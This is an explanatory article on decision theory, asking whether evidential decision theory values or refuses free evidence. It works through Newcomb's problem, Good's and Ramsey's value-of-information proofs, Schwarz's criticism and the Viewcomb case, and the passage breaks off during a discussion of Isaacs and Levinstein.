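# Does evidential decision theory seek or avoid information?

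## Choosing by evidence or by causes, and choosing whether to learn first

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. It ranks the available acts by how well things would probably stand given that the agent chose each one, and recommends the highest-ranked one. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), which philosophers developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, ranks acts by what they would bring about, not by what they merely indicate. The two rules agree in most everyday decisions, but they differ when an act is a sign of something it does nothing to cause. Finding something out can be such an act, so philosophers have argued since the late 1970s over whether an agent that follows EDT should gather information before it acts or sometimes turn information down.

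### The parts of a decision

An act is something an agent can make true by deciding, such as taking a box or studying for an exam. A state is a way the world might be that affects how the act turns out, and the agent usually does not know which state is actual. An act and a state together determine an outcome. The agent's utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

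The probability of an outcome can differ between acts, and a calculation of expected utility has to allow for this. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study. Passing is worth 5 to her if she has not studied and 1 if she has. Failing is worth −2 if she has not studied and −8 if she has. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails, so if she uses the same probability of passing for both acts, she will choose not to study. That is a mistake, because studying makes her more likely to pass. If she gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6.

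So the probabilities have to take account of the act, and the dispute is over how. The obvious tool is conditional credence. The agent's credence in S given A, written p(S | A), is its credence that both are true divided by its credence in A. It reflects every connection between an act and a state, including non-causal ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second but doesn't influence it.

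To see exactly where the theories disagree, divide the facts into those that the agent's act can influence and those that it cannot. Let K stand for a full description of the facts outside the agent's causal control. Let V(A and K) be the expected utility of doing A in a world where K holds, with everything that A might cause already averaged in. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, writes the two theories in a form equivalent to this:

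EDT: V(A) = Σ p(K | A) · V(A and K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ p(K) · V(A and K)

Both formulas sum over all the possible Ks, and the agent should choose the act with the highest total. They differ only in the weights. EDT weights each K by how likely it is given that the agent does A, whereas CDT weights it by the agent's unconditional credence in K, which is the same for every act. Under either formula, the student should study, because studying has a causal effect on her grade, and that effect is included in V(A and K), which the two theories share.

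### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case in which the formulas give different answers, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

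| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Here K is the content of the opaque box, which nothing the agent does today can alter. Suppose that the predictor is right 60% of the time, whichever way people choose, and that the agent's utility rises in step with dollars. Under EDT the sums are:

One-boxing: 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 600,000

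Two-boxing: 0.4 × 1,001,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 401,000

EDT recommends one-boxing. For CDT, let x be the agent's present credence that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any value of x, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance for this to happen. Wells calculates in *Evidence and Rationalization* that EDT favours one-boxing as long as the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than one in a thousand, so a predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is enough.

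Defenders of one-boxing point to the results. With a very reliable predictor, nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million, while nearly everyone who takes two gets a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing answer that the two groups had different boxes in front of them. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket does not make anyone rich. Defenders of two-boxing also ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whether it is empty or full, she will signal to take both boxes, and it seems odd to act against the advice that a better-informed friend is certain to give. Philosophers have not reached a consensus after more than fifty years.

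Philosophers call one-boxing a symptomatic act because it is evidence of a state of the world that it does nothing to cause. Smoking would be a less exotic example if an idea that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s were true, namely that smoking does not cause cancer and a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose someone believes this, and their credence in cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given not smoking. Cancer lowers their utility by 10 units, and smoking raises it by 1. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so they should abstain. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1, because it doesn't affect whether they have the gene.

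Supporters of EDT answer the smoking case with the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a craving, the smoker can notice the craving, which is already evidence of cancer. Lighting a cigarette then adds no further evidence, the two conditional credences become equal, and EDT recommends smoking as well. The defence is plausible for cravings, but it depends on the agent being able to notice whatever links the act to the state, which is not guaranteed in general.

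Similarity between people can also make an act symptomatic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners must each decide, without contact, whether to confess. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will choose whatever she chooses. Her expected sentence is 2.4 years given that she stays silent and 4 years given that she confesses, so she should stay silent according to EDT. According to CDT, she should confess, because confessing shortens her sentence by three years if her partner confesses and by one year if her partner does not. The partner's decision is the K here, as the content of the box was in Newcomb's problem.

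### Looking before choosing

Each of these agents makes only one choice. Often, though, an agent first decides whether to look for evidence and then chooses the act that determines the outcome. This last act is called the terminal act, and the agent chooses it with the new evidence if it looked and without it otherwise.

Wells gives an example he calls the Simple Problem. One of two opaque boxes, A and B, contains $100 and the other is empty. The agent is 75% confident that the money is in A. The agent can take either box straight away, or look inside A and then take a box.

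Taking A at once is worth 0.75 × $100 = $75, and taking B at once is worth $25. If the agent looks in A first, it will know where the money is and get $100 by choosing accordingly. Looking first is therefore worth $100, and both theories recommend it.

That calculation relies on conditionalization, the rule that an agent that learns e should replace each of its credences with its earlier credence conditional on e. If the agent sees the money in A, its credence that A is full goes from 0.75 to 1. The rule also covers weaker evidence, as when the agent cannot look but can ask a witness who is right 80% of the time about which box is full. If the witness names A, the agent's credence in A rises to about 0.92. If the witness names B, it falls to about 0.43, and the agent should switch to B. Asking first is worth 80, which is less than looking but more than the 75 from choosing without asking.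 Asking a witness who is right only 70% of the time adds nothing, because the agent would take A whatever the witness answered.

In general, to evaluate looking before choosing, the agent first calculates, for each thing it might learn, the expected utility of the best terminal act by the credences it would then have. It then averages these expected utilities, weighting each by the probability of learning that thing. For that probability, Wells uses p(e | look), the probability of learning e given that the agent looks, in the evidential version and p(e) in the causal version. The two are equal in the Simple Problem, because a decision to look inside A is no evidence about where the money is. They can differ when looking is itself a symptomatic act.

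The figure of 100 also depends on the agent expecting to update by conditionalization after looking and then take the better box. If it expected to take A regardless, looking would be worth only 75. If it expected to take whichever box it had just found to be empty, looking would be worth nothing, and it should not look.

Philosophers use the story of Ulysses to distinguish ways an agent might handle this. Ulysses must sail past an island whose sirens sing so sweetly that sailors want to stay for ever. He would most like to sail past untied, hear the song and continue home. A naive chooser assumes that any sequence of future choices is open, and so sets sail untied with that plan. Ulysses predicts that once he hears the song he will no longer want to leave, so he compares only what would really happen. If he is free he will stay on the island, and if the crew ties him to the mast he will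 get home with some humiliation, so he chooses to be tied.

In sophisticated choice, an agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when choosing now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats this as the right method on the ordinary reading of a sequence of decisions, in which the agent is free to choose again at each point. The main alternative is resolute choice, in which the agent sticks to its original plan even if it later prefers something else.

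Sophisticated choice applies to Ulysses, who needs the mast because the song will change what he wants. It also applies to an agent whose desires stay the same but who will prefer a different act after getting new evidence. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes a "reflective evidentialist", who follows EDT at each stage and believes at the first stage that she will follow it at the second. When she considers whether to look, she has to ask how she will act on each thing she might see, and what looking and then acting that way would indicate about the world. In the Simple Problem, she foresees that she will take the full box, which is what she wants beforehand.

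### Evidence that costs nothing

People have many ordinary reasons for not wanting to know things. A reader avoids reviews that give away the ending of a novel. Someone with a family history of an incurable disease declines a genetic test because a bad result would spoil the years before the illness. Neither case is a problem for decision theory. People value surprise and peace of mind, so any theory that uses utilities can count their loss as a disadvantage of learning.

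Examining the harder cases requires excluding such costs by definition. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, count an observation as free only if it costs no money, time or opportunity, nor anything else that the agent regards as a cost. This excludes having every accountant in town check a tax return, as well as the spoiler and the distressing diagnosis. The observation also must not affect any event on which the success of the later acts depends. If a buyer's inspection of a house prompts the seller to raise the price, the inspection is not free, even if the surveyor works for nothing. The observation may still change what the agent believes about those events, which is the reason for making it.

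Under this definition, looking can count as free even if it is a sign of trouble, as long as it doesn't cause the trouble. An agent's decision to look might be evidence about the contents of a box, just as one-boxing is evidence about the million, even though the agent can't change those contents. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz allows for cases in which learning leaves the value of every terminal act in every K unchanged, while the act of learning shifts the agent's credences about which K is actual.

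In the Simple Problem, free evidence is worth $25 to the agent. It is hard at first to see how its value could ever be negative, since the agent can apparently ignore the evidence and act as it would have without looking. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation. Can it ever be rational to refuse free evidence?

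## Up to 1967: the proof that free evidence never makes a decision worse

Good wrote his proof in answer to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer published in 1957. Ayer was criticising the logical conception of probability, which holds that a probability is a relation between a statement and a body of evidence, and that the meanings of the two determine its value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts Ayer's example. Someone is considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Given only that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, the probability of a win is p₁. Given that and many other facts about the race, it is p₂. Anyone would rather use p₂ when betting. But according to the logical conception, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence, so it is hard to say why p₂ is better, or why someone who knows only about the jockey should bother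 to find out more.

Others had noticed the difficulty before Ayer. C. D. Broad discussed it for five pages in a 1914 book, and John Maynard Keynes called a version of it "highly perplexing" in 1921.

Good replied in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), by considering what people use probabilities for. An agent that maximizes expected utility does at least as well, in expectation, by making a free observation before it chooses. Good remarked that this connection was "overlooked by seventeen distinguished philosophers of science", meaning Ayer and the people who discussed his paper. He anticipated the objection that his result gives people a reason to make new observations, whereas Ayer had asked why they should use all the evidence they already have. Good answered that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the same proof applies as long as consulting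 them is nearly free.

### The proof

Good used the decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In this theory, states are outside the agent's control, and the agent weights them by the same credences whichever act it is evaluating. The proof can therefore use p(K) and V(A and K) as CDT does.

Suppose the agent can choose a terminal act A now or make a free observation first. The observation will have exactly one of several possible results, e. Below, "max over A" means the highest value of any available act.

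1. If the agent chooses now, it takes the act that is best by its present credences:

   Now = max over A of Σ_K p(K) · V(A and K)

2. If it observes e, its credence in each K becomes p(K | e), and it takes the act that is best by its new credences. That act is worth:

   max over A of Σ_K p(K | e) · V(A and K)

3. Before it looks, the agent averages these values over the possible results:

   Look = Σ_e p(e) · [max over A of Σ_K p(K | e) · V(A and K)]

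4. The number p(e) is the same for every terminal act, so it can move inside the maximum. There it multiplies p(K | e) to give p(K and e):

   Look = Σ_e [max over A of Σ_K p(K and e) · V(A and K)]

5. Exactly one result will occur, so p(K) is the sum of p(K and e) over all the results. Putting this into line 1 gives:

   Now = max over A of Σ_e Σ_K p(K and e) · V(A and K)

6. Write g(A, e) for Σ_K p(K and e) · V(A and K), which is the part of A's expected utility that comes from the cases where e is true. Then:

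   Look = Σ_e [max over A of g(A, e)]

   Now = max over A of [Σ_e g(A, e)]

So the value of looking is a sum of maxima, and the value of choosing now is the maximum of a sum. Let A* be the act that is best now. For each result e, the highest g(A, e) is at least g(A*, e), because A* is still available. Summing over all results shows that Look is at least as high as Now.

The two values are equal if some single act is among the best after every possible result. Otherwise, looking is worth strictly more.

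### A tip about a horse

To put numbers on Ayer's horse example, suppose a bettor can accept or decline an even-money bet of $100 on Eclipse. Her utility is linear in dollars, and her credence that Eclipse will win is 0.4. Betting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 and declining is worth 0, so if she has to choose now she will decline.

Before she chooses, a tipster offers to tell her for free whether Eclipse will win. She thinks he is right 75% of the time, whether or not Eclipse will win. The table gives her credence in each combination of tip and result, and each row's contribution g to the value of each act.

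| Tip | Eclipse wins | Eclipse loses | g for betting | g for declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eclipse will win" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 15 | 0 |
| "Eclipse will lose" | 0.10 | 0.45 | −35 | 0 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | −20 | 0 |

The value of choosing now is the higher column total, which is 0. The value of listening first is the sum of the higher number in each row, which is 15 + 0 = 15. If the tipster predicts a win, her credence in a win rises from 0.4 to 0.30 / 0.45, or two thirds, and she should bet. If he predicts a loss, it falls to about 0.18 and she should decline, as she would have without the tip.

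If the tipster were right only 60% of the time, the tip would be worth nothing, because a predicted win would raise her credence only to 0.5, where betting and declining are equally good. The condition for a strict inequality therefore needs careful wording. Torsell writes that looking is strictly better unless the set of best acts is the same after every result. With the 60% tipster, both acts are best after a predicted win and only declining is best after a predicted loss, so the sets differ, but listening still gains her nothing.

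Good's guarantee is only about expectation. With the 75% tipster, there is a 15% chance that he predicts a win and Eclipse loses, which leaves the bettor $100 poorer than if she had not listened. Listening is still right by her own credences, because there is a 30% chance that she wins $100 by following the tip that she would otherwise have missed.

The expectation is also her own, and she may be wrong about the tipster. If 0.4 is the true chance of a win but he is right only half the time, following his tips will lose her $10 per race on average. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already separated expected gains from actual ones in 1931, in an argument about repeated bets that Torsell rediscovered as a forerunner of Good's. Torsell explains her set-up with coins drawn from a bag, where red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins 30%, and the average coin 50%. Someone who bets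 $1 at even odds on each toss expects to break even if he cannot see the colours. If he sees each coin's colour first, he can bet on heads for red and tails for blue, and expects to gain 60 cents on each red coin and 40 cents on each blue one. Hosiasson first argued that if his probabilities match the actual frequencies, the informed bettor will in fact end up with at least as much money as he would have without the information. She then dropped most of that assumption and showed that his expected gains are still no smaller. Good's theorem also concerns expectations, but it applies to any decision in Savage's framework, not only to a series of bets.

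### Ramsey's diagram

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in a two-page note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), which stayed unpublished until sixty years after his death. His proof is geometrical. He considers an agent uncertain about a proposition a, and plots the expected utility of its best act against its credence in a.

In the bet on Eclipse, the value of betting rises in a straight line from −100 at credence 0 to 100 at credence 1, while the value of declining stays at 0. The bettor takes whichever act is better, so the value of her best act is 0 up to a credence of 0.5 and then climbs with the value of betting. Curves like this are convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it.

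The tip will move her credence from 0.4 either down to 0.18 or up to 0.67. A straight line joining the points on the curve at those two credences has a height of 15 at 0.4, which is the value of choosing after the tip. The curve's own height at 0.4 is 0, the value of choosing now. The tip is worth the difference, 15. Ramsey drew the same gap, and the evidence in his diagram, like the tip, is a proposition that bears on a without settling whether a is true.

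Ramsey's result is stronger than Good's in one respect, because he assumed that the agent can adjust its act by small amounts, as a bettor can when she chooses the size of her stake. The curve then bends everywhere, so the gain is positive unless the evidence is irrelevant to a. With only two acts, the curve has straight stretches, and a tip that only moves the bettor's credence within one of them is worth nothing.

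Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954, in the book that gave Good his framework. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer discussed the value of taking a sample, and Good acknowledged their influence. Samples usually cost money, and the gap is the most that a sample is worth, so the bettor should be willing to pay the tipster up to $15.

### What the proof assumes

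In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms restates the theorem and makes its assumptions explicit. Most are easy to accept, and a bettor who violated them would have an obvious reason to avoid the tip.

The proof assumes that the agent will conditionalize on what it learns and that it knows this in advance. Lines 2 and 3 depend on this assumption because they use p(K | e) as the agent's later credence. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes. If the bettor had this worm, she would decline the bet after hearing that Eclipse will win and take it after hearing that Eclipse will lose. Listening would then be worth −35, so she should refuse the tip.

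The agent must also expect to maximize expected utility after looking, which is why line 2 has a maximum. Skyrms's example of a failure is a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. This would again make the tip worth −35 to the bettor. The theorem can also fail for agents whose aversion to risk does not fit expected utility theory.

V(A and K) must be the same whether or not the agent has looked, because the proof uses one set of values throughout. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs to light it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. The definition of free evidence excludes such tests.

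Line 5 requires the possible results to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility, and line 2 requires the agent to learn the true one and nothing more. Real observations often don't meet these conditions. Someone who glimpses a card in bad light may become fairly confident that it is red without learning any proposition for certain. Jeffrey had proposed a rule for such cases, which he called probability kinematics. The experience changes the agent's credence that the card is red, but its credences conditional on the card's being red, or not red, stay the same. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that free evidence never hurts an agent that expects to update in this way.

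Skyrms weakens the requirement further, so that the agent needs only to trust its later credences. On the supposition that it will later have a certain credence in a proposition, it must have that same credence now. For example, on the supposition that tomorrow's forecast will leave her 90% confident of rain, someone who meets this condition is 90% confident of rain now. Her present credence is therefore the average of the credences she might have later, and the theorem follows from the convexity of Ramsey's curve. Ulysses fails the condition if he thinks that the sirens will make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. On the supposition that his credence in the danger will soon fall below 0.1, his present credence is still higher than that, so he is right to avoid the song. Later writers found that the theorem can fail for some kinds of inexact observation.

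The assumption that matters most for EDT is that neither looking nor the terminal act is evidence about the states. Line 1 uses p(K) where EDT requires p(K | A), and line 3 uses p(e) where EDT requires p(e | look). These substitutions make no difference for the bettor, because neither her bet nor her listening to a tipster is a sign of how fast Eclipse will run, but they do matter when an act is a symptom of the state.

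### Schwarz's criticism

The inequality between a sum of maxima and a maximum of a sum is beyond dispute, but Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, questions whether lines 1 and 3 give the values of choosing now and of looking first. In Savage's theory, an agent evaluates an option by considering what it would lead to in each state. Good instead evaluates looking by averaging later expected utilities, weighted by the agent's present credences about what it would see. Schwarz calls this a "hand-wavy shortcut".

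The shortcut can badly overestimate the value of information. Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and that the predictor has taken this offer into account. She is almost certain that she will refuse to look and will take only the opaque box, so she is almost certain that it contains the million. If she saw the million, she would take both boxes. By line 3, looking is therefore worth nearly $1,001,000. But she expects the million to be there because she expects not to look, and if she does look, she will probably find the box empty.

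Line 1 can fail as well. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes, black or white, a woman would take if she had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who has seen where the dollar is offers her a note that names the right box with 90% probability. She can expect the whole dollar if she leaves the note unread, because the dollar is in whichever box she would then take. But if she has no idea which box she is disposed to take, each is worth 50 cents to her by line 1, so the note seems to raise her prospects to 90 cents. Line 1 fails here because it leaves out the evidence that her terminal act gives about the state.

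Skyrms argued that the theorem holds for CDT in general, provided that learning e changes neither the utility of any consequence nor its chance given an act and a state. He also noted that the theorem fails for EDT. Schwarz thinks his own cases show that the argument for CDT is fallacious. The two conditions ensure that the evidence doesn't change the payoffs, but they don't rule out a psychologist who has predicted the choice. CDT can also have trouble when looking is itself evidence of a state.

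Schwarz then rebuilds the proof without the shortcut, by asking what the agent should believe on the supposition that it looks and on the supposition that it chooses now. For EDT, supposing something means conditionalizing on it, and the proof needs two conditions:

p(e | choose now and A) = p(e | look), for every act A and result e

p(O | choose now and A and e) = p(O | look and A and e), for every outcome O, act A and result e

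The first condition is that the probability of finding e if the agent looks equals the probability that e is true if the agent does A without looking. The second is that doing A when e is true has the same prospects whether or not the agent has learned that e is true. If both conditions hold, the comparison is again between a sum of maxima and the maximum of a sum, with the same weights and values, so an agent that follows EDT never loses by looking.

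A crime novel violates the second condition, because it is less fun to read for someone who already knows the villain, whoever the villain is. Spoilers are therefore not free evidence, and the example does not refute the theorem, but Schwarz uses it to expose a gap in the proof. A reader who looks up the ending learns who did it and also learns that she now knows who did it. If each possible result includes the second fact, the results no longer cover every possibility, since she might not look up the ending. Schwarz thinks this happens in every realistic case. It is usually harmless because, for example, knowing the tip does not change what a bet on a horse pays.

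The first condition fails in Newcomb's problem when the agent may look inside the opaque box. The box is probably full given that she takes it alone without looking, and probably empty given that she looks.

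## 1978 to 1990: why evidential decision theory sometimes refuses free evidence

Philosophers found the first clear exception to Good's theorem by modifying Newcomb's problem to let the agent find out what is in the opaque box before choosing. Gibbard and Harper discussed a version of this problem in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). In 1980, Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz published a paper on betting and information-gathering in Jeffrey's theory, and Skyrms cites it for the result that Good's theorem fails in that theory. Skyrms gave his own short demonstration in 1990, using a version in which an experimenter offers the agent a peek into the opaque box, a problem Wells calls Viewcomb.

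### A peek into the opaque box

In Viewcomb, the boxes, payoffs and predictor are the same as before, but the agent may look inside the opaque box before she decides what to take. Looking is free and can't change the contents. Suppose the predictor is right 60% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and is just as accurate about people who get the chance to look.

Sophisticated choice requires her to reason backward from the final choice between one box and two. Suppose she has looked and seen the million. Her credence that the box is full is now 1 whether she takes one box or two, so her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If she has seen an empty box, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth nothing. Under EDT she should take both boxes in either case, and she knows this before she looks.

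Looking is therefore a sign that she will two-box. Only 40% of two-boxers have a full box, so Wells takes 40% as the probability that she will find the million if she looks.

| What she sees | Probability given that she looks | What EDT then recommends | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The million | 0.4 | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| An empty box | 0.6 | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Looking: 0.4 × 1,001,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 401,000

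One-boxing without looking is worth $600,000, as before, so EDT recommends it. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. EDT recommends paying to avoid the evidence and, with a 60% predictor, would recommend paying anything up to $199,000.

A CDT agent will take both boxes whether or not she looks. Since looking can't change what she does, its value to her is zero by the formulas in Good's proof, so it does her no harm.

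The refusal depends on the predictor being accurate about people who look, and Skyrms's experimenter warns the agent that it is. Suppose instead that the predictor never considered the offer and predicted only what she would take without looking. If she is sure she would have taken one box, the opaque box has a 60% chance of being full even if she looks. Looking and then taking both boxes is now worth 0.6 × 1,001,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 601,000, and EDT recommends looking.

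Two-boxing can be best whatever she sees and yet worse if she doesn't look. Imagine 1,000 people who choose without looking. Of the 500 who take one box, 300 have a full box, and of the 500 who take both, 200 do. Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers among the people with full boxes, and also among the people with empty boxes. But the one-boxers average $600,000 and the two-boxers $401,000, because more of the one-boxers had full boxes. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, and Wells points out that it occurs in Newcomb's problem. An agent who follows EDT compares the overall averages until she looks. Then she knows whether her box is full, so she compares the averages among people whose boxes match hers.

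### When looking is bad news

Good's proof gives each possible result the weight p(e), whichever option the agent is evaluating. In Jeffrey's theory the weights can change from option to option. Jeffrey drew no line between acts, states and consequences. He treated them all as propositions, and the value of a proposition is the average of its values across a set of possibilities, weighted by their probabilities conditional on that proposition. Skyrms states the formula for any set of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case. The possible results of looking are such a set, so the value of doing A without looking is:

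V(A) = Σ_e p(e | A) · V(A and e)

If the agent looks, she will do whatever is best given the result. The value of looking is:

V(look) = Σ_e p(e | look) · [max over A of V(A and e)]

This assumes Schwarz's second condition, which excludes spoilers. If his first condition also holds, so that p(e | A) = p(e | look) for every act A and every result e, Good's inequality holds again, so looking can't lower expected utility.

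A weaker condition is enough. Let A* be the act that EDT rates best without looking. Adding and subtracting the same terms splits the difference between looking and doing A* into two parts:

V(look) − V(A*) = G + N

G = Σ_e p(e | look) · [max over A of V(A and e) − V(A* and e)]

N = Σ_e [p(e | look) − p(e | A*)] · V(A* and e)

G is what the agent gains from fitting her act to the evidence. It is never negative, because A* is still available after she looks. N, the news that looking brings, is how much better or worse the circumstances for doing A* are likely to be given that she looks than given that she does A* straight away. If the weights for A* match the weights for looking, N is zero and looking is at least as good as doing A* straight away, whatever the weights for the other acts. EDT recommends refusing free evidence when N is negative and larger in size than G.

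In Viewcomb, A* is one-boxing. Switching to two-boxing gains $1,000 after either result, so G is 1,000. The probability of a full box falls from 0.6 given one-boxing to 0.4 given looking, so N is −0.2 × 1,000,000 = −200,000. G + N is therefore −199,000, as before. Wells's causal formula uses p(e) for both sets of weights, so it has no term corresponding to N.

N can also be negative without a predictor. Suppose that a woman can take a free and perfectly accurate test for a disease before she decides whether to have treatment. Her utilities are:

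| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | −30 | −10 |
| No treatment | −100 | 0 |

Her credence that she is ill, given that she skips the test, is 10%, whether or not she then has treatment. Without the test, going untreated is worth −10 and treatment is worth −12, so she would go untreated. If she takes the test, she will have treatment only if she is ill. If taking the test were not evidence of illness, taking it would be worth 0.1 × −30 = −3, which is 7 better than skipping it.

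Now suppose that people with the disease ask for the test more often than healthy people, for reasons none of them can identify. If her credence in illness given that she takes the test is 30%, the test is worth −9, still slightly better than −10. If it is 40%, the test is worth −12 and EDT recommends refusing it. In that case G is 0.4 × 70 = 28, because treatment would spare her 70 units if she is ill, and N is 0.3 × −100 = −30. So different weights lead to a refusal only when the bad news outweighs the usefulness of the result. CDT recommends the test in both versions, because taking it doesn't make her ill.

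The tickle defence applies here if she can notice what makes her want the test. Suppose she realizes that she has been feeling tired, and this raises her credence in illness to 40%, whether or not she takes the test. Treatment without the test is then worth −18 and the test is worth −12, so EDT recommends the test.

N can also be positive. Suppose that careful people are healthier and also more likely to take tests, so that her credence in illness is 5% if she takes the test and 10% if she doesn't. EDT would then recommend taking even a broken test, because going untreated is worth −5 given that she takes it and −10 given that she doesn't. So by the standards of CDT, EDT can overvalue evidence as well as undervalue it.

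### When evidential decision theory seeks evidence

In most decisions, as in the bet on Eclipse, neither looking at the evidence nor the later act is a sign of anything outside the agent's control, before or after it comes in. The formulas for EDT and CDT are then the same, so both theories give any piece of evidence the same value.

The condition allows acts to be evidence of their own effects. The student deciding whether to study is more likely to pass if she does, and EDT takes this into account, but this doesn't make her avoid information. Wells imagines a reliable book that records which of many earlier students just like her studied and which passed. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the book will show a pass rate of 20% with or without studying. Otherwise she expects it to show about 98% for those who studied and 20% for those who didn't, so her overall probability of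 passing is still 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Studying without reading the book is worth 0.1, as before. If she reads it, she will study only if it shows that studying works, which raises the value to 0.66. Her decision to study is evidence that she will pass but not evidence about what the book shows, so N is zero.

Even in Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT will want some kinds of evidence. Suppose she thinks the predictor is equally likely to be right 70% of the time or 50% of the time, and neither her choice of boxes nor her wanting to know his accuracy is evidence about which is true. Without further information, one-boxing is worth $600,000. She can settle the question by checking his track record. If he is right 70% of the time, she will one-box, which is worth $700,000. If he is right half the time, her choice is no evidence about what is in the box, so she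 will take both, which is worth $501,000. Checking first is therefore worth $600,500. The same agent would pay up to $500 to see the predictor's record and up to $199,000 to avoid seeing inside the box.

So an agent that follows EDT has a reason to refuse evidence only if its decision to look is a bad sign, either directly, as in the medical test, or because looking will lead to an act that is a bad sign, as in Viewcomb.

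### Lewis's charge

David Lewis made the best-known complaint about EDT in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He thought it gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem because it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about things the agent can't control. He also wrote that year that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, takes the complaint to be that EDT favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. An agent who takes only the opaque box gets good news about the million but gives up $1,000 that she could certainly have had.

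Lewis was criticizing one-boxing, but his image of the ostrich seems to fit Viewcomb better, since the agent there literally declines to look at what is in front of her. She declines because the box is less likely to hold a million if she looks, whereas people usually think of an ostrich as hiding its head to spare itself an unpleasant belief. She isn't avoiding such a belief, since she will open the box a moment later anyway, and she minds finding out that it is empty no more than she minds its being empty.

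Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a distinction drawn by Arif Ahmed, who would call a decision theory ostrich-like if it recommended manipulating one's own beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because it uses the agent's present credences about how things would stand if she took it. Taking the pill would make her believe that things are going well, but it isn't evidence that they are.

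Evidentialists can also answer that the refusal is consistent with the rest of their advice. Wells compares the agent in Viewcomb with a student who considers drinking a bottle of mouthwash to get out of studying. Drinking it would excuse him from studying by putting him in hospital, but it would be irrational, so he can't rationally avoid studying this way. Similarly, looking in the box would make two-boxing rational by EDT's standards, but looking is itself irrational by those standards. An adviser who followed EDT would admit that her advice will change if the client looks, and would tell the client not to look for that reason. Wells finds this advice odd but "self-reinforcing". He thinks EDT is in more trouble in other cases, where such an adviser would permit the client to look and then reverse her advice.

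The agent already agrees that taking both boxes is better than taking one if the box is full, and also if it is empty, so this defence can't assume that she expects to make a mistake after looking. She objects to the plan of looking and then two-boxing whatever she sees, because people who carry it out usually find an empty box. Ulysses, by contrast, expects the sirens to distort his judgement. A causalist will reply that since she accepts both conditional judgements and knows that the box is either full or empty, she should accept two-boxing now. But that is the usual argument for two-boxing in the original problem, and anyone who one-boxes has already rejected it.

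### A case with no later choice

Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis that EDT mismanages the news, but they don't think Newcomb's problem shows this. Other theories also recommend one-boxing, for reasons unrelated to news. Under functional decision theory, for example, the agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure had a different output, and she counts the predictor's forecast among the things this output influences. Isaacs and Levinstein are also fairly lenient about the $1 fee for not seeing the contents. The agent pays it to stop herself from later making a choice she now considers worse. If she could commit herself to one-boxing, she would do that and keep the dollar.

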